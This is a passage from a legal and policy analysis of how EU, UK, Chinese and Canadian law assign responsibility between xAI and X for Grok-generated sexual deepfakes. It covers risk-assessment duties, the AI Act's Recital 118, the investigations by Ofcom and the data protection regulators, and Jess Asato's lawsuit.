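Hosts in the EU have a weaker shield. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a service is not liable for content it stores at a user's request as long as it does not know the content is illegal and removes it quickly once it does. A victim's report can therefore end the protection, which it generally does not do under Section 230. (The Act's duty on very large platforms to assess and reduce risks applies separately, whether or not a platform is liable for a particular post.)

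The exemption is meant for neutral hosts. In L'Oréal v. eBay (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace loses the exemption if it plays an "active role" that gives it knowledge of or control over the content, for example by helping sellers promote their offers. Ordinary automated recommendation is not an active role in this sense. In a 2021 ruling on YouTube, the court held that indexing videos and suggesting them to users did not by itself show that YouTube knew of specific illegal ones. European law on recommendations is therefore closer to the Fifth Circuit's position than to Anderson.

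Grok's reply is different because the exemption covers only what users provide, and the Act's preamble excludes information that comes from the service itself. X could argue that Grok stores a picture "at the request of" the person who asked for it, but that person supplied only an instruction, and the company owns the account that publishes the picture.

The Court of Justice considered a similar problem in Louboutin v. Amazon (2022), where one company also had two roles. Amazon sells its own goods alongside those of outside sellers, some of whom were offering red-soled shoes that allegedly infringed Louboutin's trade mark. The court held that Amazon might itself be using the trade mark if a reasonably observant shopper would think Amazon was selling the shoes. National judges had to consider whether Amazon presented all the listings in the same way, put its own logo on them, and stored and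 shipped the goods. The ruling concerned trade marks, not host immunity, so it does not bind anyone deciding a case about Grok. But its reasoning depends on how the service appears to the public, which suits an integrated company, because a reply from an account called Grok on a platform with the same owner looks like a statement by the company.

In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI after Grok wrongly stated on X that Campact, a German campaign group, received taxpayers' money. The court held xAI responsible for the statement as its own, even though Grok had generated it. The order is brief and provisional, and it concerned one factual claim in text. Still, it applied directly to the developer, and Campact did not have to find out who had prompted Grok.

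In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, a team that included two Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors, applied German criminal law to hypothetical cases of AI-made CSAM. They concluded that the person who deliberately generates the material is normally the main offender. The individual legally responsible for the model can be guilty of assisting, but only with intent, which can include knowingly accepting the risk. The company itself cannot commit a crime under German law. Whether a provider is liable may depend on how good its moderation was and whether it offered features for sharing the results, so running a distribution platform could count against a company that also develops the model. This is a scholarly reading of the statutes that no court has yet confirmed.

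### The new Product Liability Directive

The defect route will soon be much clearer in the EU than in the United States. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product and treats the developer as the manufacturer. Any injured person can claim, whether or not they bought or used the product. They must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses, which would help a victim who cannot see Grok's filter settings.

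Under the directive, a third party's act that contributes to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. A developer therefore could not escape liability simply by blaming the user who typed the prompt, though it could still argue that misuse alone does not make a tool defective.

For victims of fake nudes, the main obstacle is the kind of harm the directive covers, which includes death, physical injury, damage to property and medically recognised psychological harm. An invasion of privacy does not qualify by itself. A woman who developed clinical depression could have a claim, but humiliation and anger alone might not be enough. The directive also treats software as a product, but not the content of digital files. A claimant would therefore have to base the claim on the generator rather than the picture, much as Garcia had to separate the app from the words of its characters.

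The new product liability rules also have little effect at the distribution layer. Online marketplaces can be liable in some circumstances for defective goods they appear to sell, but a social network that merely shows people a harmful image is not in that position. The rules don't cover the images from last winter either, because xAI released that version of Grok too early for them to apply. A substantial update after 9 December could bring the model within the rules.

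### China's answer

Since 2023, Article 9 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* has made companies that offer generative AI to the public legally responsible as "producers" of online content. Chinese law elsewhere distinguishes producers from the platforms that carry their content, so an AI company cannot claim merely to host what its users requested. A company that discovers illegal output must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the model, for instance through further training.

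ByteDance therefore has both producer duties for its AI tools in China and platform duties for the apps where people share the results. The last of the producer duties requires the company to prevent its tools from generating more such images, which a takedown rule usually does not require.

Other countries would need to adapt the rule before adopting it. Chinese regulators enforce it within a system of censorship, where "illegal" content includes political speech that would be lawful in the United States or Europe, so developers have a strong incentive to refuse any doubtful request. The rule also doesn't specify how much a victim can recover or how the developer and the user should divide the damages. A country could treat AI companies as the producers of their models' output without adopting China's content restrictions.

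## Risk-assessment duties on large platforms in the EU and the UK

Host immunity and product liability determine who is liable for a harmful image after someone has made it. The EU and the UK also require large platforms to look for such risks in advance and reduce them. These duties concern how a company designs and runs its service, so they mostly avoid the question of whether the user or the company is the author of Grok's output. When one company develops the model and runs the platform, applying the duties requires deciding how much of its business counts as the service.

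### How the EU duties work

The Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, put X in this group in April 2023, along with Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. It directly supervises their compliance with these duties.

Article 34 requires each platform to assess the "systemic risks" that come from the design of its service "and its related systems", or from the way people use it. The Act lists four groups of risk:

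- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and the rights of the child
- harm to elections, public debate and public security
- gender-based violence, and harm to minors, public health or people's physical and mental well-being

A tool that undresses women and children in photographs falls into at least three of these groups. The platform must consider how likely and how severe each risk is. It must repeat the assessment every year and before launching any function "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks.

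Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks the platform has found. The Act's examples include redesigning a feature, testing an algorithm, changing how moderators work and marking deepfakes. An independent auditor checks the platform's compliance once a year. Article 42 requires the platform to send its reports to the Commission and later publish them, though it can leave confidential material out of the public version.

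Before X added the "Edit image" button in December 2025, it should therefore have assessed whether the button would increase the supply of illegal images. It had good reason to expect this, because people had been using Grok to undress women since May. X should then have tested safeguards, such as refusing to change the clothes of real people, and sent the Commission a report before the launch. X announced the clothing safeguard on 14 January, after Grok's account had posted millions of images.

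Article 35 can apply to the generator in this case only because the generator is part of the platform. When fake images of Taylor Swift spread in 2024, X had to reduce the risk from images made elsewhere, but the Commission could not have used the same articles to make Microsoft change its image generator, Designer. Integration therefore brings the model under a platform law, provided that regulators treat the model as part of the platform.

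In the terms of the worked example, these duties are closer to negligence than to strict liability. The Commission can demand internal documents and carry out inspections, so it can show what the company neglected much more easily than a victim could. However, a fine would not compensate the people in the pictures, who would have to sue separately.

### The Commission's case on Grok

The Commission was asking about Grok well before the surge. On 19 September 2025, three months before X launched the image-editing tools, it sent X a request for information that covered, among other things, antisemitic content Grok's account had posted in mid-2025.

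On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X. Its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), sets out two main questions. The first is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks from Grok's functions, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being. The second is whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before deploying functions with a critical impact. Failing to send that report could be a breach even if X's safeguards proved adequate.

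On the same day, the Commission extended its December 2023 case to cover all the systemic risks of X's recommendation system. That includes X's switch to a recommender based on Grok, according to the full announcement published by IT-Online. Grok may therefore both generate a picture and help decide who sees it. If the same weakness affects both uses, the system could miss an abusive request and then miss the resulting picture when it ranks posts. The Commission is examining the two uses in separate cases, but a good risk assessment would consider them together.

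Once the Commission opened the case, national regulators could no longer enforce the Act over the same suspected breaches, though Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is assisting the Commission. The Commission could accept binding commitments from X, issue a decision, or impose interim measures if X did not make "meaningful adjustments" to its service. In early December 2026 there was no sign that it had done any of these or issued preliminary findings. Vergnolle (2026) treated the outcome as open in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, published on 3 December.

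This dispute is separate from the €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X in December 2025 over its blue checkmarks, its advertising records and its failure to give researchers enough data. In July the Commission accepted corrective measures from X, but these concerned the breaches behind that fine, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). None of those breaches concerned X's risk assessments, though the failure to share data has some bearing on Grok, because X also declined to give Fontana and colleagues the data they asked for.

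X is challenging the fine at the EU's General Court. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X, and the Commission said it was ready to defend its decision (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A win for X would not settle the questions about Grok, but it could make the Commission more cautious. Vergnolle argued that European regulators already face intense American pressure to enforce the Act less.

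Cases like this are slow. The Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and published preliminary findings on scam adverts on 3 December 2026, more than two and a half years later. At that pace, X would not receive preliminary findings on Grok until the second half of 2028, although the Commission promised to prioritise the case.

The Meta findings also indicate how the Commission judges a risk assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta failed to assess the risk of scam adverts properly and, separately, failed to do enough about it. Meta's reports had identified the risk, but the problem remained largely unchanged over its first four annual reports. The Commission also objected that Meta had not studied particular tactics closely enough, such as AI-made adverts that impersonate public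 figures. If those findings stand, a platform that never discussed its own image generator would have an even weaker defence than Meta. Meta can still reply before the Commission reaches a decision.

In November, the Commission made another preliminary finding, against the "rabbit hole" effect of TikTok's recommendations (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). The Meta and TikTok cases both concern what a platform shows people, while in the Grok case the Commission is applying the same articles to a tool that makes the content.

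### Is Grok part of X?

Vergnolle studied the three annual risk reports X had produced by then and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. Vergnolle also examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok, and found that Grok comes in three variants rather than as one uniform service. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's own service or a "related system" under Article 34, and that X should have assessed it in either case.

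The reports also treated protecting minors mainly as a matter of checking users' ages and controlling what children could see. One report called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on X as low risk. An assessment focused on children who use X can easily overlook a child who has no account but whose photograph an adult uploads to Grok.

The published reports do not mention Grok, but X may have considered it in passages it removed as confidential. The reports may also be out of date. The Commission put X and Meta's platforms under these duties on the same day, and it has already examined Meta's fourth reports, so X should have completed a fourth too. That report may well discuss Grok, but this would not excuse the earlier omissions, because X had been adding Grok to its platform in various ways since 2024.

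X has a reasonable argument for a narrower reading. The Commission designated X, not Grok, as a very large platform. Article 34 names recommendation, moderation and advertising among the systems that a platform must consider. On this view, "related systems" are the ones that make the platform work, not every product that its owner connects to it. Otherwise, YouTube might have to assess everything people do with Google's Gemini because some of them use it to make YouTube clips.

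Both sides can cite the Commission's announcement. It described Grok as a tool developed by "the provider of X", which treats the developer and the platform as one provider even though they are separate legal entities. But the Commission's questions cover only Grok's functions within X, which suggests that the Commission isn't using the Act to examine the separate Grok app.

X's duty to assess the risk from a Grok picture under Article 34 should probably depend on where someone makes the picture. Grok's public replies and the "Edit image" button are part of X on any sensible reading, since X added the button. If someone makes a picture in the Grok app and posts it on X, X has to consider the risk from the post, as it would for any upload. If the person never posts the picture, the risk doesn't come from X's design or from anyone's use of X, so Article 34 probably doesn't apply. The 7,000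 images that a stepfather in Wyoming allegedly made from one photograph would fall outside it unless some of them reached X. The Grok app would have the same duties as X only if it were a platform or search engine with at least 45 million users in the EU.

X would still have problems with its reports under this middle reading. The reading's weakness is that an integrated company could escape some of its duties by moving a risky function from the platform to a separate app.

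### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act might cover what the platform rules miss, because it applies to AI models and the systems built on them. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

A model embedded in a very large platform could therefore be subject to two sets of risk duties. Recital 118 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, is meant to avoid this duplication. Under the recital, the Digital Services Act's risk rules apply to the embedded model, and the corresponding AI Act duties "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover emerge in the model.

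If Grok could help someone build a biological weapon, the exception could well apply, because the Digital Services Act was not written to address that danger. The developer would then have to meet its AI Act duties in full. The Digital Services Act clearly covers illegal content and gender-based violence, however, so the exception would not apply to abusive images, and the presumption would hold for the risk that Grok actually created on X.

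The AI Act's presumption does little harm if the platform has properly assessed the model. But if X left Grok out of its assessments, the presumption would rest on an assessment that nobody had done. The wording makes this worse, since the presumption seems to apply to any platform subject to the risk rules, whether or not it has complied with them. The better reading would require a company to point to an actual assessment that included the model. The company should also have to be consistent, so if Grok counts as embedded in X under the AI Act, X should not be able to call it a separate product in its risk report.

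The presumption has limits. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but the EU's Court of Justice has long held that they are not binding in themselves. Recital 118 applies only "to the extent" that a platform embeds the model, so the developer keeps its ordinary duties for the Grok app. It covers only the duties that correspond to the platform rules, so it excludes copyright duties, for example.

Even without the presumption, the duties on models might have done little about photographs edited to undress people. In 2025, xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, but they have more discretion over what they find. The image generator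 may also be a separate model from the one that writes Grok's text, and training it may have taken too little computing power to reach the threshold for the strictest duties. Those duties would then apply to the text model but not to the image generator.

The presumption therefore saves a careful company some duplicated work, but it also lets a careless one avoid assessing the model. The Commission could narrow this gap considerably by stating that a platform benefits from the presumption only if its risk report covers the model.

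### The AI Office's new powers

Article 75 of the AI Act sets out who enforces the Act against a company with several roles. It originally gave powers to the AI Office, part of the Commission, when the same provider had developed both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the article, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

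According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office now has exclusive supervision if the model and the system come from the same provider or corporate group. It also supervises any AI system built into a very large platform or search engine. This includes an AI system that is itself such a platform, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. National authorities keep control in certain listed cases, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

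Because the new wording refers to corporate groups, companies like Musk's can no longer put a model and a chatbot in separate subsidiaries and argue that no single provider developed both. Grok on X qualifies for supervision by the AI Office on two grounds, because the same group owns the model and the chatbot, and because the chatbot is built into a very large platform. The separate Grok app qualifies on the first ground alone, so the AI Office can supervise it even if the Digital Services Act does not apply.

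The AI Office can enforce only what the AI Act already requires. The Act had no specific ban on making sexual images of real people until 2 December 2026, when a ban on nudification tools took effect.

The Commission now enforces both Acts against Grok and X. This should make it harder for the company to tell one regulator that the problem belongs to another, and it lets officials compare what the company has reported about each layer. But if the Commission is slow or gives way to political pressure, no other authority can readily step in under either Act.

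### Ofcom's investigation of X

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened an investigation on 12 January, two weeks before the Commission did. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), names the legal entity that provides X in the UK.

The UK's Online Safety Act imposes duties similar to the EU's. X has to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to stop people encountering the most serious kinds, and remove such content quickly once it knows about it. It must also reduce the risk that people use the service to commit certain crimes, including intimate image abuse and CSAM offences. These duties took effect in March 2025, so they applied throughout the period when people used Grok to digitally undress others on X.

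British law also requires an assessment before a launch. Ofcom is examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). "Significant" sounds like a lower threshold than the EU's "critical impact", but giving every user a tool for altering other people's photographs would probably meet both.

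Integration complicates the British definition of user-generated content, on which many of these duties depend. The Online Safety Act can treat a bot as a user, but only if neither the platform's provider nor anyone acting on its behalf controls the bot. Another company's image bot could therefore count as a user of X, while Grok might not. X could argue that Grok's replies are the company's own content and fall outside the duties, but that would conflict with its blaming users for Grok's pictures. Ofcom also has a good answer, because the Act covers content that a user generates with an automated tool, and somebody asked Grok for each of these pictures. Ofcom evidently thinks the Act applies, since it could not otherwise have opened this case.

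In February, Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" in which its researchers would test X and Grok from accounts and devices it controls, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. These tests can show how Grok behaved in February and March, but Ofcom needs X's internal records to establish what the company knew in December. It has used its legal powers to demand information.

In May, X agreed to review reports of illegal hate and terrorist content more quickly. Ofcom confirmed that this was separate from its investigation into Grok (Figueiredo, 2026, *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*). X has made formal concessions to both the Commission and Ofcom this year, but neither set resolves the Grok cases.

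Ofcom narrowed the investigation on 14 October. It had found that some pornography on X was visible, in certain circumstances, to accounts that had not passed an age check. X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside the duties on protecting children from harmful content without making findings on them. The narrower case still includes the main questions about Grok, since intimate image abuse and CSAM are illegal content. Ofcom noted that the age-check problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

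By then, the investigation had entered a phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). But Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had not issued the provisional notice that must come before any finding against X. It hoped to publish another update before the end of the year.

### The gap for stand-alone chatbots

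Ofcom initially considered investigating xAI as well. On 3 February it explained why it could not investigate illegal images made with the separate Grok service. The Online Safety Act covers services where users encounter each other's content, search services and services that publish pornography. As Ofcom (2026) set out, a chatbot is outside the Act altogether if it meets three conditions:

- people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users
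- it does not search several websites or databases to produce its answers
- it cannot generate pornography

A chatbot that fails one of these tests is still only partly covered. If it searches the web for some answers, the pictures it makes without searching are generally outside the Act unless people can share them with other users of the chatbot or the pictures are pornographic. If they are pornographic, the company must keep children from seeing them.

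Digital Policy Alert summarised this as a decision that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction, but Ofcom's position was narrower. It was still considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks. Ofcom could therefore act if a child was able to view pornography on the Grok service, but under this Act it could not act because an adult had used the service to make illegal images of a child. (Making such images is a crime under other British laws, which the police enforce.)

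The result is close to the rule in the worked example that penalises only spreading, and it gives an integrated company another reason to move its image generator into a separate app. The same picture can fall under quite different rules depending on where someone makes it and what happens next:

| Where Grok makes the picture | EU Digital Services Act | EU AI Act | UK Online Safety Act, December 2026 |
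|---|---|---|---|
| In a public reply on X | Covers making and spreading | AI Office supervises, but developer may benefit from the presumption | Covers both, on Ofcom's approach |
| In the Grok app, and the user posts it on X | Covers the post; making is disputed | AI Office supervises | Covers the post, generally not the making |
| In the Grok app, and the user keeps it | Probably does not apply | AI Office supervises | Generally requires only age checks, for pornography |

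The British government can now close this gap by regulation but has not yet done so. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law on 29 April, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*. The Act, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, lets ministers make regulations to reduce the risks from "illegal AI-generated content" and from the use of AI services to commit serious listed crimes.

The power is unusually broad. Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* reported that the version proposed while the bill was before Parliament would let ministers amend any part of the Online Safety Act in relation to such content. Ministers can therefore respond to new products without a new Act of Parliament, but important choices about private conversations and lawful speech may get less parliamentary debate as a result.

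On 8 December the government opened a seven-week consultation on how to use the power. It sought views on how, rather than whether, to close the gap, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026), and it proposed a new category of AI services for Ofcom to oversee. The consultation covers chatbots, image, video and audio generators, and AI tools that act on a user's behalf. In the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), the government illustrated the problem with the example of Grok, a separate service that Ofcom could not investigate in the same way as X.

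Companies in the new category would have to assess the risk that their services produce illegal content and take steps to reduce it. Ofcom could fine them up to £18 million or 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, as it already can with platforms. The developer of Grok would then have its own duties for what the model generates, in addition to X's duties as a platform. The government still has to decide which services to include, exactly what they must do, and whether one company may cover its model and its platform in a single assessment. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year.

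## Data protection law: two companies answering for the same image

On 3 February 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026), the UK's data protection regulator, opened formal investigations into both X's European company and xAI over their use of personal data in relation to Grok. The ICO did not face the obstacle that, as Ofcom explained the same day, prevented Ofcom from investigating illegal images made with the separate Grok service.

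Data protection law covers information about identifiable people. A photograph of a real woman is personal data when she posts it, when Grok alters it and when the altered version appears on X, so the same rules apply to both the model and the platform. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain largely kept after Brexit, most duties fall on the data controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. A company can be a controller without being an author or publisher.

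A fake nude of a real woman counts as information about her even though it doesn't show her real body. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada reasoned that a deepfake, though inaccurate, is a person's information because it appears to be about that specific person. A picture of an invented person is usually not personal data, so data protection laws don't cover some AI-made CSAM.

Data protection law covers pictures that never leave the app. The GDPR exempts people who use data for purely personal or household purposes but, according to its preamble, not companies that provide the means for doing so. A man who makes fake nudes of a colleague and shows nobody might be exempt, but the developer is not. The Digital Services Act probably does not apply to such a case.

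### The Canadian findings

Canada has produced the most complete decision so far. In January the Privacy Commissioner opened complaints against X Corp., as the platform's operator, and X.AI LLC, as Grok's developer. On 11 June the Commissioner found that both had broken the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA). The Act applies to organisations that collect, use or disclose personal information in the course of business, including foreign ones with a "real and substantial connection" to Canada. Each company met that test through its own customers and revenue, so the Commissioner did not have to treat the sister companies as one.

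The Commissioner distinguished three versions of Grok:

| Version | Who runs it | Who can see the picture by default |
|---|---|---|
| Grok on X, the chatbot built into the platform | X Corp. | The user, and anyone with a link the user shares |
| @Grok, the account that replies in threads | xAI, on X Corp.'s platform | Anyone who can see the thread |
| The separate Grok app and website | xAI | The user, and anyone with a link the user shares |

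Users may not have noticed that they were moving between two companies. X's "Edit Image" button sent them to xAI's website, grok.com, where they altered the picture and could then post it back on X.

Both companies argued that users were responsible. X Corp. told the Commissioner that any use of personal information to make and share a picture was "initiated and determined by the user". xAI said that the person who typed the prompt collected and used the information. Both companies added that users had personal and artistic purposes, and that PIPEDA therefore did not require the companies to get consent.

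The Commissioner rejected this partly because of the companies' privacy policies. xAI stated in its policy that it collected prompts, uploaded images and Grok's outputs to provide its service, and X Corp. had a similar policy for posts. Users chose the photographs and wrote the prompts, but the companies, as a business, had built, deployed and hosted the tool that turned them into sexual images.

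The Commissioner held that the companies needed express consent from the person in the picture, but neither company had a process for obtaining it. Organisations generally need express consent when information is sensitive, when people would not expect the use, or when the use could cause significant harm. Sexual deepfakes meet all three conditions.

The Commissioner accepted that checking consent might be impractical on a general social network or an open chatbot. But that did not excuse the companies, because their own product designs had created the difficulty. If they could not verify consent, they needed safeguards that effectively prevented the images.

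PIPEDA also limits organisations to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The Commissioner weighed the sensitivity of the information, the business need, the available alternatives, and the harm against the benefits. The companies had a genuine interest in offering an image generator, but not one that allowed non-consensual sexual deepfakes. The Commissioner also found that they could have built a less invasive tool "at a comparable cost" by adding strong safeguards before launch, but gave no figures for this.

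### What each company had assessed

The companies' privacy impact assessments, which examine a product's risks to people's privacy, are the strongest evidence of how responsibility can get lost between sister companies. X Corp. had assessed Aurora, the image model that Grok began using in December 2024. In July 2025 xAI replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving a real person's face. X Corp. did not add Grok Imagine to its assessment until March 2026, eight months later and well after the December scandal. In the updated assessment, X Corp. even cited that scandal as evidence that its incident response worked.

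xAI had assessed Grok in general but never @Grok separately. It argued that the account merely combined two existing services, generating a picture and posting it on X, and involved no new use of data. The Commissioner replied that the combination had its own privacy impact, because everyone with access to the thread could see the result. xAI had also rated the occasional sexual deepfake as a "low" risk, partly because it limited how many requests people could make without logging in. It had not considered that large numbers of users might make such images.

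Before the surge, neither company had assessed Grok Imagine posting its pictures through a public account. A single company could have made the same mistake, but splitting the work between two companies made it easier for each to assess only its own part.

The findings also help explain why the share of revealing images on X fell before X announced its ban on 14 January. xAI told the Commissioner that it had blocked @Grok from answering requests for such images on 8 January and extended the block to the other versions of Grok on 14 January. The companies had been investigating the problem since 28 December, and the Commissioner considered the delay of more than ten days too long.

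Their evidence of improvement was thin. X Corp. reported that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half, but it was unclear what total had halved. X Corp. had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users. xAI could not estimate how many abusive images people had made in its app and on its website, because it had no reliable way to count them.

### Recommendations without orders

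The Commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine on all their products until they could show that their safeguards were sufficient. They refused, disputing the findings and arguing that their newer safeguards made a suspension unnecessary. The newer safeguards included better detection of requests to remove clothing and of images of minors.

The two companies agreed to the other recommendations. They promised a formal process for anticipating privacy problems, annual independent audits of all three versions of Grok, and regular monitoring for deepfakes that got past the safeguards. They also offered quarterly reports with supporting evidence. Some of this work was due within six months, around December 2026. The Commissioner recorded the complaints as well-founded but unresolved.

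The investigation obtained documents and commitments that outsiders would not otherwise have seen, but the companies rejected the only recommendation that would have taken the generator offline. They could refuse because the Commissioner had no power to order a suspension. In a news release on the findings, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) called for powers to issue orders and impose financial penalties, and for a legal duty to assess high-risk activities in advance.

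### The Irish and British inquiries

Regulators in Ireland and the UK can issue orders and fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for the most serious breaches. Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads on X for the EU because the platform's European company, X Internet Unlimited Company, is in Dublin. The Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an inquiry into that company on 17 February. It is examining whether the company had a lawful basis for using people's data, designed the service to protect them, and carried out the required impact assessment.

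The Irish inquiry covers both the creation and the publication of the images, but only through Grok's functions within X, and it names only the company that runs the platform. If that company responds that xAI controlled the generator, the regulator will have to decide how far a platform is responsible for a tool its sister company developed. The ICO is investigating both companies, so it can compare their accounts and can also examine the developer's responsibility for anything that happened outside X.

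The law firm Macfarlanes, in *X marks the spot*, called the ICO's investigation "arguably the more straightforward regulatory path", but the ICO had apparently still not published a decision by early December. The Irish regulator had not published one either.

The Irish regulator has got faster results on a different problem, the flow of data from the platform to the model. The Data Protection Commission (2025) had already opened an inquiry into the use of Europeans' public X posts to train Grok. In November 2026, X confirmed that, at the regulator's request, it had stopped training models on information about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered (EconoTimes, *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, 2026). In December, the regulator announced that several unnamed companies had promised not to train models on private communications (*DPC statement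 on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, 2026). A company can simply stop training on a set of data, but making an image generator safe is much harder to define or check.

### The Russmedia ruling

The Irish regulator can draw on a ruling that the EU's Court of Justice gave on 2 December 2025, a few weeks before the surge. In 2018 someone anonymously placed an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace, publi24.ro, that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia, which owned the site, removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court reversed this because it considered Russmedia a mere host.

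The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement, although a user had written it. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), a marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. It must then check whether the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent. If neither is the case, it must refuse to publish unless another legal exception applies. It must also take measures against other sites copying the advertisements. The Court held that a marketplace cannot avoid these duties by relying on host immunity.

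Under the Court's reasoning, a party is a controller if it influences the use of data for its own purposes and so helps determine why and how the data is used. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, notes that Russmedia's terms let it copy, modify and pass on users' content, that it allowed anonymous advertisements, and that it set the parameters for their distribution. The Court's adviser, the Advocate General, had instead treated the marketplace as a "processor" that handles data on someone else's behalf and need not check every advertisement.

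Many social networks have similar terms and also make money from distributing users' posts. Commentators disagree about whether they have the same duties. Woods thought the ruling could apply to ordinary posts and to non-consensual intimate imagery. Korpisaari (2026), in *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment*, cautioned that the ruling may have depended on Russmedia's unusually broad rights over content, and read it as creating no general duty to monitor users' posts.

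Hamburg's data protection regulator proposed a compromise in *Praxisfolgen des Russmedia-Urteils* (2026). Social networks can be controllers if they spread personal content in their own interest, for instance by ranking it for profit. Once someone reports an unlawful picture, the platform must remove it and try to stop recognisably identical ones. To protect free expression, platforms should not normally have to check private users' posts in advance without a specific reason, but they must take reasonable precautions against commercial accounts unlawfully publishing sensitive data.

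That distinction would be awkward for X. xAI told the Canadian Commissioner that @Grok was in many ways "like any other user account on X". If so, it is a company-run account, and on the Hamburg reading X would have to take precautions before publishing sexual pictures of real people. X could hardly claim that it had no practical way to check them, because its sister company controlled the generator.

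The ruling might not survive under the newer Digital Services Act. The Court relied on wording in the older e-Commerce Directive that excluded data protection from its scope. The Digital Services Act applies "without prejudice" to the GDPR, and Woods thought it unclear whether this would change the result. Korpisaari and the Hamburg regulator both concluded that host immunity still does not cover data protection claims. Either way, X would keep whatever immunity it has against other claims, such as defamation.

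### Jess Asato's claim

Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, is testing whether an individual can use the same law against a developer. In January 2026, after Asato criticised deepfake pornography, someone used Grok to make pictures of her in a bikini, according to AP's *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026). Users generated a video of her "being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault". In June she sued xAI at the High Court in London for breaching data protection law and for misuse of private information, a civil wrong that English judges developed to protect privacy. Slaughter and May's *Who answers for AI* reports that she wants damages, a declaration that xAI acted illegally, and an order to stop further breaches.

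The developer, by then called SpaceXSI, filed its defence on 29 October. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports two main arguments. First, SpaceXSI says that it removed the images that broke its terms, including the video, and that reasonable people would recognise the rest as "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible". It argues that Asato could therefore have no reasonable expectation of privacy in them.

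This argument has some force, because misuse of private information traditionally concerns real secrets. But in McKennitt v Ash (2006) the Court of Appeal held that a claim depends on whether the information is private, not on whether it is true. Moosavian (2026) argues in *How misuse of private information can protect the targets* that judges could develop the law step by step to cover sexual deepfakes. The defence is also more persuasive for a crude joke than for a realistic picture that viewers might believe.

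SpaceXSI also argues that it did not breach data protection law, partly because it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". A similar argument failed in Canada, and Russmedia had not written the advertisement either. British judges may consider the Russmedia ruling, but it doesn't bind them.

Asato responded that the company "wants to have it both ways". By her account, it admits that it built the model, rewrote users' requests to add its own graphic details, took images from across the internet, and published the results from an account it controls. If she is right about the rewriting, the company helped decide what the pictures would show, which could also weaken its claim to immunity in the United States.

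Asato wants the court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" so that Grok cannot make manipulated images of her. SpaceXSI denies that she is entitled to this. The company could comply by having Grok recognise her face in any photograph that a stranger uploads, but this would require it to hold biometric data about her and would protect only her. Blocking sexual edits of all real people would avoid both problems, but a court may hesitate to order that in a claim by one person.

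### Sharing responsibility between controllers

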